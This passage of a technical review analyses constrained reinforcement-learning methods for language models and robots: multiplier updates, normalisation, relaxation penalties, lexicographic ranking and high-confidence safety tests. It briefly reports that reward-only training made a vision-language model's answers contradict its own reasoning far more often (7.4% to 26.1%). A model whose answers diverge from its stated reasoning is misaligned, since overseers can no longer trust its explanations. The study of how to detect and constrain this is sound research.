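All the models met their limits on the training problems. The drop on new problems is nearly ten percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, even with separate normalisation, although Girgis and colleagues describe the drop as small. At 7 billion parameters, combining first produced shorter but less correct answers, averaging about 120 tokens (word fragments) compared with 257 for normalising first.

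A 95% limit is feasible in principle, since every problem in GSM8K has a correct answer, but a small network may be unable to meet it. To choose a feasible limit, the developer needs to know roughly what the model can achieve, but developers often train the model to find that out.

### When normalisation removes the signal

Girgis and colleagues warn that a single infeasible constraint could stall progress on the others and halt training altogether. They do not test this, but the normalisation could cause it. If a limit is so strict that every response in a group violates it, they all have the same cost. Subtracting the mean then leaves zero, so the cost provides no learning signal, whatever its multiplier. The violation still keeps raising the multiplier, and the softmax moves weight from the reward and the other costs onto this one.

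Combining the scores first would avoid this failure. A cost that is the same for every response also drops out of σ_S, so dividing by σ_S restores the remaining scores to full strength. Jointly infeasible limits are different because some responses break one limit and some break another. The costs therefore vary within groups, and the model continues to receive a signal from each cost.

Separate normalisation also removes part of the effect of units. Recording a cost in units ten times finer no longer changes its normalised score, but still makes its multiplier rise ten times as fast. In the two-action example with both limits at 0.3 and plain multipliers, the violations are 0.036 and 0.364 with separate normalisation, compared with 0.004 and 0.396 without it. Costs that count violations as zero or one, as in all three of these tests, avoid the problem because they share units.

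In exchange, the method solves a slightly different problem. If one response in a group of 16 violates a limit, its normalised cost is 3.9, but if eight do, each one's is 1, so a violation counts for more when it is rarer in its group. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, so the formula for π_λ only approximately describes the policy the method produces.

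### Faithful GRPO

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) constrained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about the positions of objects in images. When they rewarded the larger model only for correct answers in the right format, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but the share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%.

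They added three constraints, each a minimum score:

- Consistency, at least 0.95: a language model judges whether the answer follows from the reasoning.
- Semantic grounding, at least 0.95: a second judge checks each sentence's claims against the image.
- Spatial grounding, at least 0.7 in the text and 0.65 in the list of settings: the program compares the regions that the model points to with the correct ones.

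The first two scores count only when the answer is correct. Otherwise the model could satisfy the constraints with coherent but wrong answers.

The program normalises each score separately, as Constrained GRPO does. The multipliers start at 1, follow the plain update with a step size of 0.05 and cannot exceed 5. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.2% accuracy, and only 1.7% of its answers contradicted its reasoning.

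The adaptive multipliers explain little of this improvement. With all three multipliers fixed at 1, accuracy was 66.3% and the rate of contradictions was 1.1%. Adaptation added 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and slightly increased contradictions. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that separate normalisation is the main cause of the improvement. Adding consistency and spatial grounding to the reward before normalising gave 65.0% accuracy and 4.2% contradictions. The obvious fixed weight of 1 worked here, although Roy and colleagues found no fixed weights that worked for three requirements. Normalised scores have comparable scales, which may make a good fixed weight much easier to guess.

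Separate normalisation strengthens constraint scores that vary only a little within a group of responses, but a score that is the same for every response still becomes zero and has no effect. Their argument that separate normalisation solves the problem of constant scores therefore goes too far.

It is also unclear whether the limits were compatible. The semantic-grounding score averaged 86.0% on the benchmarks, well below the limit of 95%. The benchmarks use different questions and a different judge from training, so this does not show that the model missed the limit during training. If the training score had also stayed at 86%, the multiplier would have risen from 1 to its cap of 5 in about 890 updates and then acted as a fixed penalty. If all three multipliers had reached the cap, the task reward would have received one sixteenth of the total weight.

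### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues address oscillation with an optimistic primal-dual method, which predicts the next policy and multipliers and uses those predictions to correct the actual update. They demonstrate it on a problem almost identical to the single-limit example with d_1 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.6, the standard update failed to converge, while the optimistic one converged to the correct policy.

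In the language-model experiment, the multiplier update uses 2v_t − v_{t−1} in place of the latest violation v_t. If the violation is already shrinking, the multiplier rises less, which reduces the overshoot. Over time, these updates sum to the accumulated violation plus the current one. As long as the multiplier does not hit its floor at zero, this is the same as PID control with K_P = K_I and K_D = 0, a setting that Spoor and colleagues tried on navigation tasks with mixed results.

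Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on a 7-billion-parameter model with one safety limit, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the limit and scored higher on helpfulness than the standard method. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the comparison shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings better, not that it beats a well-tuned standard method.

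Their theorem covers several constraints and guarantees that the final policy, not just an average over training, approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For a neural network, it guarantees only that the policy gets close to the optimum. Both versions assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy strictly satisfy every constraint. In the neural-network version, the network must be able to represent such a policy.

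Optimism does not help when the limits conflict. Once the violation stops changing, 2v_t − v_{t−1} equals v_t, and the correction disappears. The experiment's implementation updates the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier may grow even faster. With a step size of 0.5 and a constant violation of 0.1, it would grow about 150-fold every 100 updates.

### Limits for different groups of people

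So far each reward or cost model has represented a single view of what is helpful or harmful. When groups of people disagree, training one reward model on everyone's judgements hides the disagreement. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers in nine comparisons out of ten, and the other 20% prefer long answers just as often. Annotators then choose short answers in 74% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores short answers higher for everyone. More data will not correct this, because the model already summarizes the pooled comparisons accurately.

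*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot represent sufficiently different preferences. The method learns separate rewards for groups with different preferences and trains the model to maximise the welfare of the worst-off group. This objective has no cost limits, so it cannot be infeasible, but it requires the groups' scores to be comparable.

Latham and Moharrami instead set a limit, requiring the average reward of a protected group to reach a minimum J_min while they maximise the average reward of a target population minus a KL penalty. As with Safe RLHF's cost model, comparisons alone do not fix a zero point. Adding a constant to all of the group's scores for a prompt changes none of its preferences, but it can raise the group's average reward from below J_min to above it. They therefore require J_min to be on the same calibrated scale as the reward. They also mention that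 requiring a certain improvement over the starting model avoids the problem.

Measuring improvement from the starting model also helps with feasibility. If the minimum for every group is to be no worse off than before, the starting model satisfies all the minimums, so they cannot conflict. Requiring improvements for several groups can still create a conflict. For example, if one group gains only from action A, the other gains only from action B, and each must get its preferred action at least 70% of the time, this is the two-action example with both limits at 0.3.

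The scale of each group's scores would then influence which group's minimum goes unmet. In the standard preference model, a group whose members answer comparisons consistently has larger differences between scores. Its shortfall is therefore numerically larger, and its multiplier rises faster, as it would if its cost were recorded in finer units. Under the plain update, the more consistent group would get more of what it wants, even if it had no more at stake than the others.

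With a single protected group, feasibility is easy to check. Always choosing the response with the group's highest score gives the group its best possible average, so if that average is below J_min, the minimum is impossible. With several groups, every group can pass this check even when no policy meets all the minimums at once, so Latham and Moharrami assume the Slater condition.

Their second algorithm, for one group, does not assume that the problem is feasible. It raises J_min by the estimated error in the group's scores and looks for a policy that exceeds this stricter minimum. If it finds none, it stops and reports that it could not certify one, much as high-confidence safety tests return no policy when they cannot confirm one. Stopping does not prove that the original minimum is impossible to meet, because the search is guaranteed to succeed only if the true margin is more than twice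 the error, and too little data can also cause it to stop.

Latham and Moharrami's experiment maximises a safety score while requiring a minimum helpfulness score, using about 74,000 training comparisons. It does not involve real groups. For each prompt, the policy only chooses between two stored responses, so no language model is trained. The minimum is set 70% of the way from the starting policy's helpfulness to the highest achievable value, so it is guaranteed to be feasible. The estimated shortfall fell from 0.239 to 0.0006.

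### Which studies assume that the limits are feasible

| Study | Assumes a policy with room to spare? | Treatment of limits that no policy can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | No formal assumption in the main text | None in the main text; uses a single limit |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | No formal assumption in the main text | Bounded multipliers; thresholds 10% higher made training ignore the KL term |
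| Girgis and colleagues | No formal assumption | Limits adjusted to model size; warning that one infeasible limit can halt training |
| Kancheti and colleagues | No formal assumption | Cap of 5 on each multiplier, for stability |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, including for policies the network can represent | None |
| Latham and Moharrami | Yes, one policy for all the limits | The single-limit algorithm stops if it cannot certify a policy |

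None of these six studies trains a language model on limits known to conflict. The multipliers would still diverge under the plain update, but there are only predictions, from theory and small examples, of how quickly a language model would lose helpfulness, which limit it would break and how far it would drift from its starting point.

The missing experiment would be simple to set up with two costs that add up to one for every response. For example, one cost could be 1 for responses of up to 100 words and 0 for longer ones, with the values swapped for the other cost. If the average of each cost is limited to 0.3, a model can easily meet either limit alone, but no model can meet both because the two averages must add up to one.

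## Tests of three alternatives: relaxing the limits, ranking them, or returning no solution

A developer who suspects that limits conflict can choose how training handles the conflict, rather than leaving the result to depend on units and step sizes. Training can loosen the limits for a specified penalty, satisfy them in a fixed order, or end without a policy. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on small problems. Each gives a different outcome for the two-action agent with both limits at 0.3.

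### Loosening the limits at a price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat each limit as provisional. The agent may loosen limit i by an amount u_i, the relaxation, but loosening costs h(u), a price that the designer writes down before training. The problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) − h(u) subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i + u_i for every i.

Its Lagrangian is

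L(π, u, λ) = J_R(π) − h(u) − Σ λ_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i − u_i).

Loosening limit i by a small amount ε adds ε · ∂h/∂u_i to the price and takes ε · λ_i off the penalty. At the best relaxation these two amounts are equal for every limit, which gives

∇h(u) = λ.

The paper sets minimum benefits instead of maximum costs and uses ξ for tightening, so u = −ξ and the same condition reads ∇h(ξ) + λ = 0. The multiplier is also the shadow price, the reward gained by loosening a limit by one unit. The agent therefore loosens each limit until the reward gained from a further unit equals the increase in h. Ding and colleagues prove that this balance exists under mild conditions and is unique if h is strictly convex.

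Take h(u) = 10(u_1² + u_2²) in the example. For p between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent needs relaxations of p − 0.3 and 0.7 − p, so it maximises

2p − 10[(p − 0.3)² + (0.7 − p)²].

Setting the derivative, 22 − 40p, to zero gives p = 0.55. The relaxations are 0.25 and 0.15, and the multipliers are 20 times as large, 5 and 3. The multipliers differ by 2, the reward for A, so the penalised scores of A and B are equal.

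The multipliers stay finite because the loosened limits move towards the costs. The multiplier update now depends on J_Ci(π) − d_i − u_i, and with this h the best relaxation for a given multiplier is u_i = λ_i/20. As a multiplier rises, its limit therefore loosens until the remaining violation is zero. Substituting this relaxation into the update gives the shrinking multiplier update of Lu and colleagues. A designer who adds that shrinkage to a training run with conflicting limits has in effect put a quadratic penalty on relaxation.

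The general proof reuses the Slater argument. If the agent loosens the limits far enough, any policy satisfies them strictly, so the relaxed problem has a Slater margin even when the original problem has no solution. In the example, setting p = 0.5 and loosening both limits by 0.25 leaves a margin of 0.05. This margin bounds the sum of the multipliers by 10, and the true sum is 8.

Finite multipliers can still be large. The table shows the outcome for h(u) = α(u_1² + u_2²).

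| α | p | Relaxations | Multipliers | Reward's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 and 0 | 1.4 and 0 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 5 and 3 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.21 and 0.19 | 21 and 19 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.2005 and 0.1995 | 401 and 399 | 0.12% |

At α = 1, the penalty for relaxing the limits is so small that the agent ignores limit 1. At α = 1,000, the outcome is almost exactly the default least-squares compromise, and the reward is too weak for a neural network to learn from reliably.

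With a quadratic penalty on relaxation, the agent also loosens limits that do not conflict with anything. With only the limit d_1 = 0.3 and h = 10u_1², it settles at p = 0.4, although p = 0.3 was available, because the first small amount of relaxation adds almost nothing to the penalty. Adding 3u_1 to the penalty and requiring u_1 ≥ 0 keeps the agent at 0.3 in this example, since loosening the limit increases the reward by only 2 per unit. With both limits in force and the same linear term added for each, the agent still ends at p = 0.55, with multipliers of 8 and 6. However, to choose the linear term's coefficient, the designer needs a rough idea of the shadow price when the limits are compatible.

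### The robot-monitoring tests

Ding and colleagues tested relaxation on problems that start with infeasible limits. In one, a robot moves among three locations, with S0 between S1 and S2, and must leave S0 after every visit. Later steps count for less, so an endless run is worth 10 units of time in total. The robot is rewarded for time at S0, but it must also score at least 7 at S1 and 9 at S2. Each unit of time earns 1 at S1 and 1.2 at S2.

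The two minimums therefore require 7 and 7.5 units of time, but the robot has only 10. Either minimum can be met alone, since a robot that heads straight for S1 and stays there averages 9.0 over the three starting points, and one that does the same at S2 averages 10.8. The limits are jointly infeasible in the strict sense, which makes this a rare test of the problem.

Both versions of the algorithm loosened one minimum more than the other. With the test's penalty of 0.1(u_1² + u_2²) on relaxation, the published settings imply that the exact optimum relaxes the minimums by 5 and 4.2, to 2 and 4.8, and leaves about 4 units of time for S0. This is much more relaxation than the conflict requires, since the least-squares compromise falls short of the original minimums by only 2.9 and 2.4. However, the robot must leave S0 immediately and never return to achieve that compromise.

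The other monitoring test used three areas on a 10 × 10 grid, with the same minimums and a relaxation penalty coefficient of 0.08. This time the comparison included a method without relaxation, whose policy did not monitor S0. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. Leaving S0 unmonitored is what the least-squares compromise would produce, and it is reasonable if the minimums take priority over reward. The test shows that relaxation lets reward influence the policy again. Whether 0.08 was the right coefficient depends on how much the robot's owner values each area.

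The evidence also comes from small problems with exact calculations rather than neural networks trained on samples. On a random problem with 20 states, the basic algorithm oscillated at the lowest penalty tested for loosening the limit, α = 0.03, while an optimistic version converged. The problem required a score of 8, but the highest achievable score was 5.56, so the agent had to loosen the limit by at least 2.44 whatever the penalty.

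Choosing h still means choosing weights. The coefficient 10 in the example is as much a judgement as any penalty weight, and it depends on units in the same way. If someone records cost 1 in units ten times finer and forgets to adjust h, the violations become about 0.005 and 0.395 in the original units. But others can read h before training and dispute it, and step sizes no longer affect the eventual split. The penalty weight also rises with the violation, so it doesn't push the agent to one extreme as a fixed penalty does.

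### Satisfying the limits in order

Ranking the limits requires no exchange rate between their violations. If limit 1 comes first, the agent may choose A at most 30% of the time, and within that range p = 0.3 gives the smallest violation of limit 2. The agent then meets limit 1, violates limit 2 by 0.4, and gets a return of 0.6. If limit 2 comes first, p is 0.7, and the agent meets limit 2, violates limit 1 by 0.4, and gets a return of 1.4. Neither answer depends on the units or the step sizes.

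Researchers call such an order lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) rank whole objectives in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent maximises the first objective, then maximises the second among the policies that are best or nearly best on the first, and so on. One version learns a separate table of action values for each objective. It goes through the objectives from the top down and discards every action whose value is more than a small tolerance below the best.

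Their other version adjusts a policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. Once training reaches a score k_1 on the top objective, it improves the next objective while keeping the top score above k_1 minus the tolerance. This constraint is always feasible, because the agent has just met it. The designer also doesn't need to know in advance what level of safety is achievable, which Skalse and colleagues present as an advantage over cost limits.

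But ranking objectives is stricter than ranking limits. An agent that first minimises cost 1 never chooses A, even though the designer would have accepted 30%. It earns nothing and exceeds limit 2 by 0.7. Something similar happened in an experiment where an agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares while random shoves moved it 10% of the time. The value-based lexicographic agent was the safest agent tested but earned no reward. The two policy-based lexicographic agents were about as safe as the reward-constrained method of Tessler and colleagues and earned more.

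In another experiment, a car had to cross a busy junction. None of the methods, lexicographic or not, reduced collisions much below the rate of a random driver, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That description fits only if driving on is acceptable when the agent cannot avoid collisions, and ranking collision avoidance above reaching the destination suggests that it is not acceptable.

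Thresholds make ranking more like setting cost limits, because the agent moves on to the next objective once the current one is good enough. They also make learning harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most value-based learning, does not apply to the few earlier lexicographic methods. Those methods therefore had no theoretical guarantees, and some agents failed to reach their goal.

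In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine ranking with limits for agents that learn only from recorded data. Their motivating example is a car that must avoid collisions first, obey traffic rules second, and consider fuel and comfort last. Their method minimises each cost in turn among policies that meet the higher-ranked limits, then maximises reward among policies that meet every limit. They report fewer violations and better performance than constrained baselines on a standard set of offline tasks.

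This procedure orders the phases of training but does not settle a conflict. In the two-action example, no policy is left for the reward phase. That phase also penalises each cost with its own multiplier. Under the plain update that Yang and colleagues give for a single cost, these multipliers would start to diverge, and a long reward phase could then move the agent back towards the default compromise.

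### Priority constraints in convex optimisation

Two papers from 2026 do address conflicts directly, using the augmented Lagrangian method. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) train a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions under ranked constraints. They give each rank its own penalty strength, which is also its multiplier's step size. Unequal step sizes produce a weighted least-squares compromise, so shrinking the ratio of the lower-ranked strength to the higher-ranked one to zero gradually gives the top rank all the weight.

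They prove that in convex problems the learner satisfies the top-ranked constraints, then minimises the violation of the others, then copies the expert as closely as those two goals allow. The top-ranked constraints must be feasible on their own. If all the constraints are compatible, the method solves the original problem.

Their experiment uses a simulated car on a closed track where a pedestrian may suddenly step onto a crossing. One constraint caps the car's total acceleration. The other requires the car to brake at v²/(2d) or harder, where v is its speed and d is the free distance to the pedestrian. At 10 metres per second with 10 metres of free road, the car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder, so a cap of 4 would rule that out. The expert's braking varied in strength, and some of its runs ended in collisions.

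| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration cap only | 31% |
| Both constraints at the same level | 14% |
| Pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |

When the two constraints were treated equally, the policy violated both less than the expert did but satisfied neither, as the least-squares theory predicts. This is encouraging because the policy was a neural network, which the convex theory does not cover. But the training problem is easier than reinforcement learning, because the program checks the constraints at recorded states that do not change with the policy.

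Ranking the limits by step size can slow the multipliers' growth but does not keep them bounded. Andrews and colleagues used a constant strength of 15 for the pedestrian constraint and 5/(i + 1) for the acceleration cap in round i. If the two-action example used these values with limit 1 ranked first, λ_2 would reach only about 29 after a million rounds, and λ_1 would be about 2 higher.

In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints*, Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita (2026) keep the multipliers bounded by first shifting the constraints. In each round, the algorithm finds the smallest shifts that make the constraints compatible, penalizing shifts to high-priority constraints increasingly heavily. It then updates the multipliers for the shifted problem, which always has a solution. The shifts converge to those that minimize violations of the top-ranked constraints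 first, and then violations of the lower-ranked ones.

They tested this on a network of 400 nodes in which the top row supplies goods and the bottom row needs them. Halving the supply made the constraints infeasible. Demand and the balance of flows had priority over the supply figures. The method converged in nine rounds, with multipliers of overall size about 54 and 21. The standard method's multipliers passed 10¹¹ within twenty rounds, partly because the method also multiplied its penalty strength by five each round.

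The best shift adds back exactly the supply that the experiment had removed, so the method solved the original problem again and ended with the same multipliers as in the version with full supply. This is mathematically correct, but a real warehouse cannot ship goods it does not have, however the constraints are ranked. A designer therefore has to exclude physical facts, such as the flow equations of a CMDP, from the constraints that may be relaxed.

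Yamakawa and colleagues cover only convex problems with equality constraints. A small CMDP written as a linear program could fit this form, but a neural agent would have to estimate the smallest shifts, which is a hard learning problem.

### What a strict order ignores

The main weakness of ranking is that, because it does not depend on the units of each cost, the agent will accept any loss on a lower limit for any gain on a higher one, however small. Suppose that one unit of cost 2 does a hundred times as much harm as one unit of cost 1. With limit 1 ranked first, the agent still stops at p = 0.3, although moving to p = 0.31 would break limit 1 by 0.01 and reduce the harm from cost 2 by a hundred times as much as it increased the harm from cost 1.

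Ranking the limits also affects how people set them. If limit 1 ranks first, tightening d_1 from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers p by the full 0.2, twice as much as under the least-squares compromise, and raises the violation of limit 2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Whoever sets limit 1 can therefore move the policy as far in their favor as they like. Tightening limit 2 has no effect on the policy, so the team that sets it has no reason to ask for a stricter limit than it needs.

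A tolerance makes the ranking less strict. If the agent may exceed limit 1 by 0.05, it can move to p = 0.35 and reduce the violation of limit 2 to 0.35. But choosing the size of the tolerance is another trade-off in the units of the cost. The tolerance can also add up over an episode. Skalse and colleagues bound the loss on the top objective by τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance for each decision and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 10.

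### Returning no policy

A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that limits the probability of returning an unsafe result. Thomas and colleagues introduced the framework in 2019. The designer defines a function g that is positive for unsafe policies, and a tolerated failure rate δ. For random training data D, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

It may also return "No Solution Found", which is defined as safe. Without this option, no algorithm could meet the guarantee when the limits conflict or there is too little data.

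Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts from the Safe RLHF approach of Dai and colleagues and splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate on one set. It then has the candidate answer the prompts in the other set, scores the answers with the cost model, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

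average + t × (standard deviation)/√m.

Here m is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen δ. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no solution. During training, the algorithm uses a stricter limit so that the candidate has a good chance of passing.

In the two-action example, a test on both costs would reject every candidate, because the measured averages always sum to 1. This keeps the policy from being used, but the multipliers can still diverge during training, since HC-RLHF trains its candidate with ordinary dual ascent.

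The published experiments did not test what happens after the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", because it never did so. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and no returned model was unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee if the resampled training sets behave like independent ones.

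Chittepu and colleagues ran a more informative comparison with stricter limits. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on the average cost score, one run for each. Safe RLHF met the limits down to −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Since HC-RLHF found a policy that met −12, both limits were feasible, and Safe RLHF missed them because its training failed to find such a policy. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55% and Safe RLHF's on 30%, with the rest tied, so the stricter training did not simply produce refusals.

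The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, not harm itself, and it depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

### What happens after "no solution"

Chittepu and colleagues leave the practitioner to decide what the system does when the algorithm returns no solution. The practitioner might go back to the base model, so returning no solution is safe only by convention. Dai and colleagues' training cut the share of harmful responses about twentyfold, and a developer who went back to the starting model because the trained one narrowly failed a test would lose that improvement.

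A developer can delay the release of a chatbot, but a machine that is already operating may have no harmless default. A car approaching a pedestrian has to brake, steer or continue, and each of these is a policy with its own costs. The two-action agent also has to act. If its fallback is always to choose B, it exceeds limit 2 by 0.7, which is worse than any of the compromises above. A fallback therefore needs to be tested in the same way as the candidate before anyone relies on it. If it fails too, the developer still has to compare two policies that both break the limits.

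The other drawback of returning no solution is the risk of false alarms. An algorithm may return no solution because the limits conflict, but it may also do so because training failed to find a policy that meets them, as in Roy and colleagues' experiments, or because the test had too little data.

A test with too few episodes can often reject a policy that meets the limit. Suppose the two-action agent has only the limit d_1 = 0.3 and a policy with p = 0.25, which meets it. With δ = 0.1, the test rejects this policy more than half the time if it uses 100 episodes, and about 1% of the time if it uses 1,000.

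Pessimistic training can even create a conflict between limits. HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated cost. With a batch of 64 responses and 1,000 test prompts, its published formula would make that multiple about 0.73. If a developer applied the same margin to both costs in the example, with limits of 0.6, the policy p = 0.5 would have an adjusted value of 0.86 for each cost. No policy would meet both limits during training, although p = 0.5 meets them without the margin and would easily pass the final test.

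Frequent false alarms tempt developers to try again. If they train ten unsafe candidates and test each on fresh data with δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. The 10% bound on the failure rate then holds for each attempt but not for the model they release. Dividing δ by the number of planned attempts restores the bound for the released model but makes each test harder to pass.

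### Who decides, and when

| Response | Who decides the trade-off | When | Violations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier update | Whoever sets units and step sizes, usually without meaning to | While setting up training | 0.2 and 0.2 with equal step sizes |
| Relaxation | Whoever writes h | Before training, though the amounts emerge from it | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| Ranking | Whoever orders the limits | Before training | 0 and 0.4 with limit 1 first |
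| No solution | Whoever chooses the fallback or revises the limits | After the failed test, unless the fallback was fixed earlier | None until someone chooses a fallback |

People may find it easier to agree on a fair rule if they decide early, because nobody yet knows which team will lose. But they also don't know what the trade-off will be. A designer may rank limit 1 first, expecting a small excess elsewhere, and discover only after training that cost 2 is 0.4 over its limit. With relaxation, the designer can see how the costs respond to different penalty weights, but has to repeat the training for each weight.

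Returning no policy leaves the decision until people know the most, because they have the candidate's measured costs. At that point, they may also be under the most pressure to release something. The message "no solution" alone gives them little help. The weights that certify a conflict would be more useful, because they identify the limits that cannot all be met at once.

A designer can combine the approaches by strictly ranking the few limits that nothing could justify violating, penalizing any relaxation of limits where a small excess is tolerable, and testing the final policy on new data. None of the papers above tests such a combination on conflicting limits.

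## How published work sets its cost limits

Whether cost limits conflict depends on their values, which researchers take from benchmarks, trial runs, round percentages and learned models. With most of these methods, researchers consider each limit separately, so they cannot detect a conflict between limits.

### A limit inherited from a benchmark

The Safety Gym benchmark counts unsafe interactions, such as entering a hazard or hitting a vase, and leaves the limit to the user. Early experiments on it used a limit of 25, as *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) notes, and later work kept it. In a 1,000-step episode, this limit allows unsafe interactions 2.5% of the time. *OmniSafe* (2023), which introduced the software library of that name, calls 25 the target cost for a safe policy and applies it to both navigation and speed-limit tasks. Spoor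 and colleagues use 25 for all four of their tasks without giving a reason.

Using the same cost limit on every task makes algorithms easier to compare, but the limit is stricter on some tasks than on others. In OmniSafe's results, agents trained without constraints have average costs of 56 to 58 when a car drives to a goal, and 159 to 205 when a simpler robot crosses a more crowded course. A limit of 25 therefore requires a cut of a little over half on the first task and about 85% on the second. When Spoor and colleagues varied the limit, return rose almost linearly with the permitted cost, so the trade-off curve had no bend that would make one limit a natural choice.

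Some researchers adjust the limit to the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses 5 for walking robots and 20, 35 and 40 for the navigation tasks Goal, Push and Button. These limits rise with the difficulty of the task, so they reflect what agents can achieve rather than how much damage unsafe contacts do. An agent is allowed twice as many unsafe contacts on Button as on Goal because Button is harder.

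Limits are also hard to compare across papers because costs have different units. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets limits of 0.08 for a swimming robot, 25 for a hopping robot and 1,200 for a humanoid that has to stand up, but we can't tell from these numbers alone which limit is strictest.

The usual Safety Gym setup prevents joint infeasibility because it combines every kind of unsafe contact into one cost with one limit. But it also treats stepping through a hazard and colliding with a vase as equally bad. If a designer gives each kind of contact its own limit, the limits may be jointly infeasible, even if each one is the conventional 25.

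### Limits taken from trial runs

A designer who doesn't know what range of costs to expect can measure it before setting a limit. According to Roy and colleagues, Zhang and others did this in 2020 for simulated robots. Zhang's group trained agents without constraints, recorded the typical costs, and then ran the constrained method with limits suited to that range.

A limit based on the unconstrained cost depends on the algorithm as well as the task. On one OmniSafe task, the average unconstrained cost was 201 for a simple policy-gradient method and 46 for TRPO, a more sophisticated one. A limit set at half that cost would be about 100 for the simple method and 23 for TRPO.

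Calibration also misses conflicts between limits when it treats each cost separately. In the two-action example, an unconstrained agent always chooses A, so cost 1 is 1 and cost 2 is 0. Compared with these values, a limit of 0.3 looks demanding for cost 1 and too loose to matter for cost 2. Measuring the lowest achievable value of each cost does not reveal the conflict either, because each cost can reach zero on its own. No policy meets both limits, even though each limit passes both checks.

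The designer can avoid this by basing all the limits on the costs of a single policy. If some tested policy has costs of 0.45 and 0.55, then limits of 0.5 and 0.6 are jointly feasible, and that policy satisfies the Slater condition with a margin of 0.05. This only works if the limits are looser than the policy's costs. Limits set below the costs of an unconstrained agent are not guaranteed to be jointly feasible.

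Another option is to train under several limits and compare the results. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, limits a cost based on actuator power to 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 or 144, which are 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the largest limit. The two strictest limits made the playing less accurate with the algorithm CPO, but with CUP the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing. Any policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so the CUP result must come from training rather than the task. Both algorithms still exceeded the 4.32 limit after 5 million steps. That limit may be impossible to meet, or it may only take longer to reach.

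Varying one limit does not show whether it conflicts with the others. Testing every combination would show this, but four values for each of five limits would require 1,024 training runs.

### Limits as frequencies

Roy and colleagues avoid the calibration phase by using indicator costs, which are 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. The expected discounted total of such a cost is

J_C(π) = Z × Pr(event), where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … up to the end of the episode.

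Here Pr(event) is the probability that the event happens at a given step, with later steps counting for less. With γ = 0.99 and long episodes, Z is about 100, so "at most 1% of the time" means a limit of 1 on the discounted total. Dividing by Z lets the designer set the limit to 0.01 instead. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over a batch of steps, which gives early and late steps equal weight.

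The designer then knows that every sensible limit lies between 0 and 1, and can explain the limit to someone who has never seen the code. A minimum is also easy to restate as a maximum, so "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time".

Stating cost limits as frequencies makes some conflicts easy to spot by counting, though it does not prevent them. If at least one of several events must happen at every step, their limits have to add up to at least 100%. The two-action agent always chooses A or B, so it cannot meet a limit of 30% on each. The conflict in Ding and colleagues' monitoring task can be found with the same kind of count, since the robot needs 14.5 units of time and has 10.

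Counting does not reveal conflicts that come from how the environment works. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to be late on at most 5% of trips and to drive fast in a corridor on at most 5% of trips. These percentages don't show whether it can arrive on time without driving fast, which depends on the corridor's length and the schedule.

A target frequency can also be a round number that nobody has shown to be achievable. Girgis and colleagues set a 99% target for each of three constraints in their driving experiment. They did not require perfect compliance because a reward that drops to zero after any violation gives the model little to learn from. On the real test scenes, even a rule-based planner with privileged information avoided at-fault collisions only 94.4% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 98.8% of the time. No method in their comparison reached 99% on either measure.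 Those scenes come from a deliberately difficult test set, so the targets may have been feasible on the training scenes, but the comparison provides no evidence that they were.

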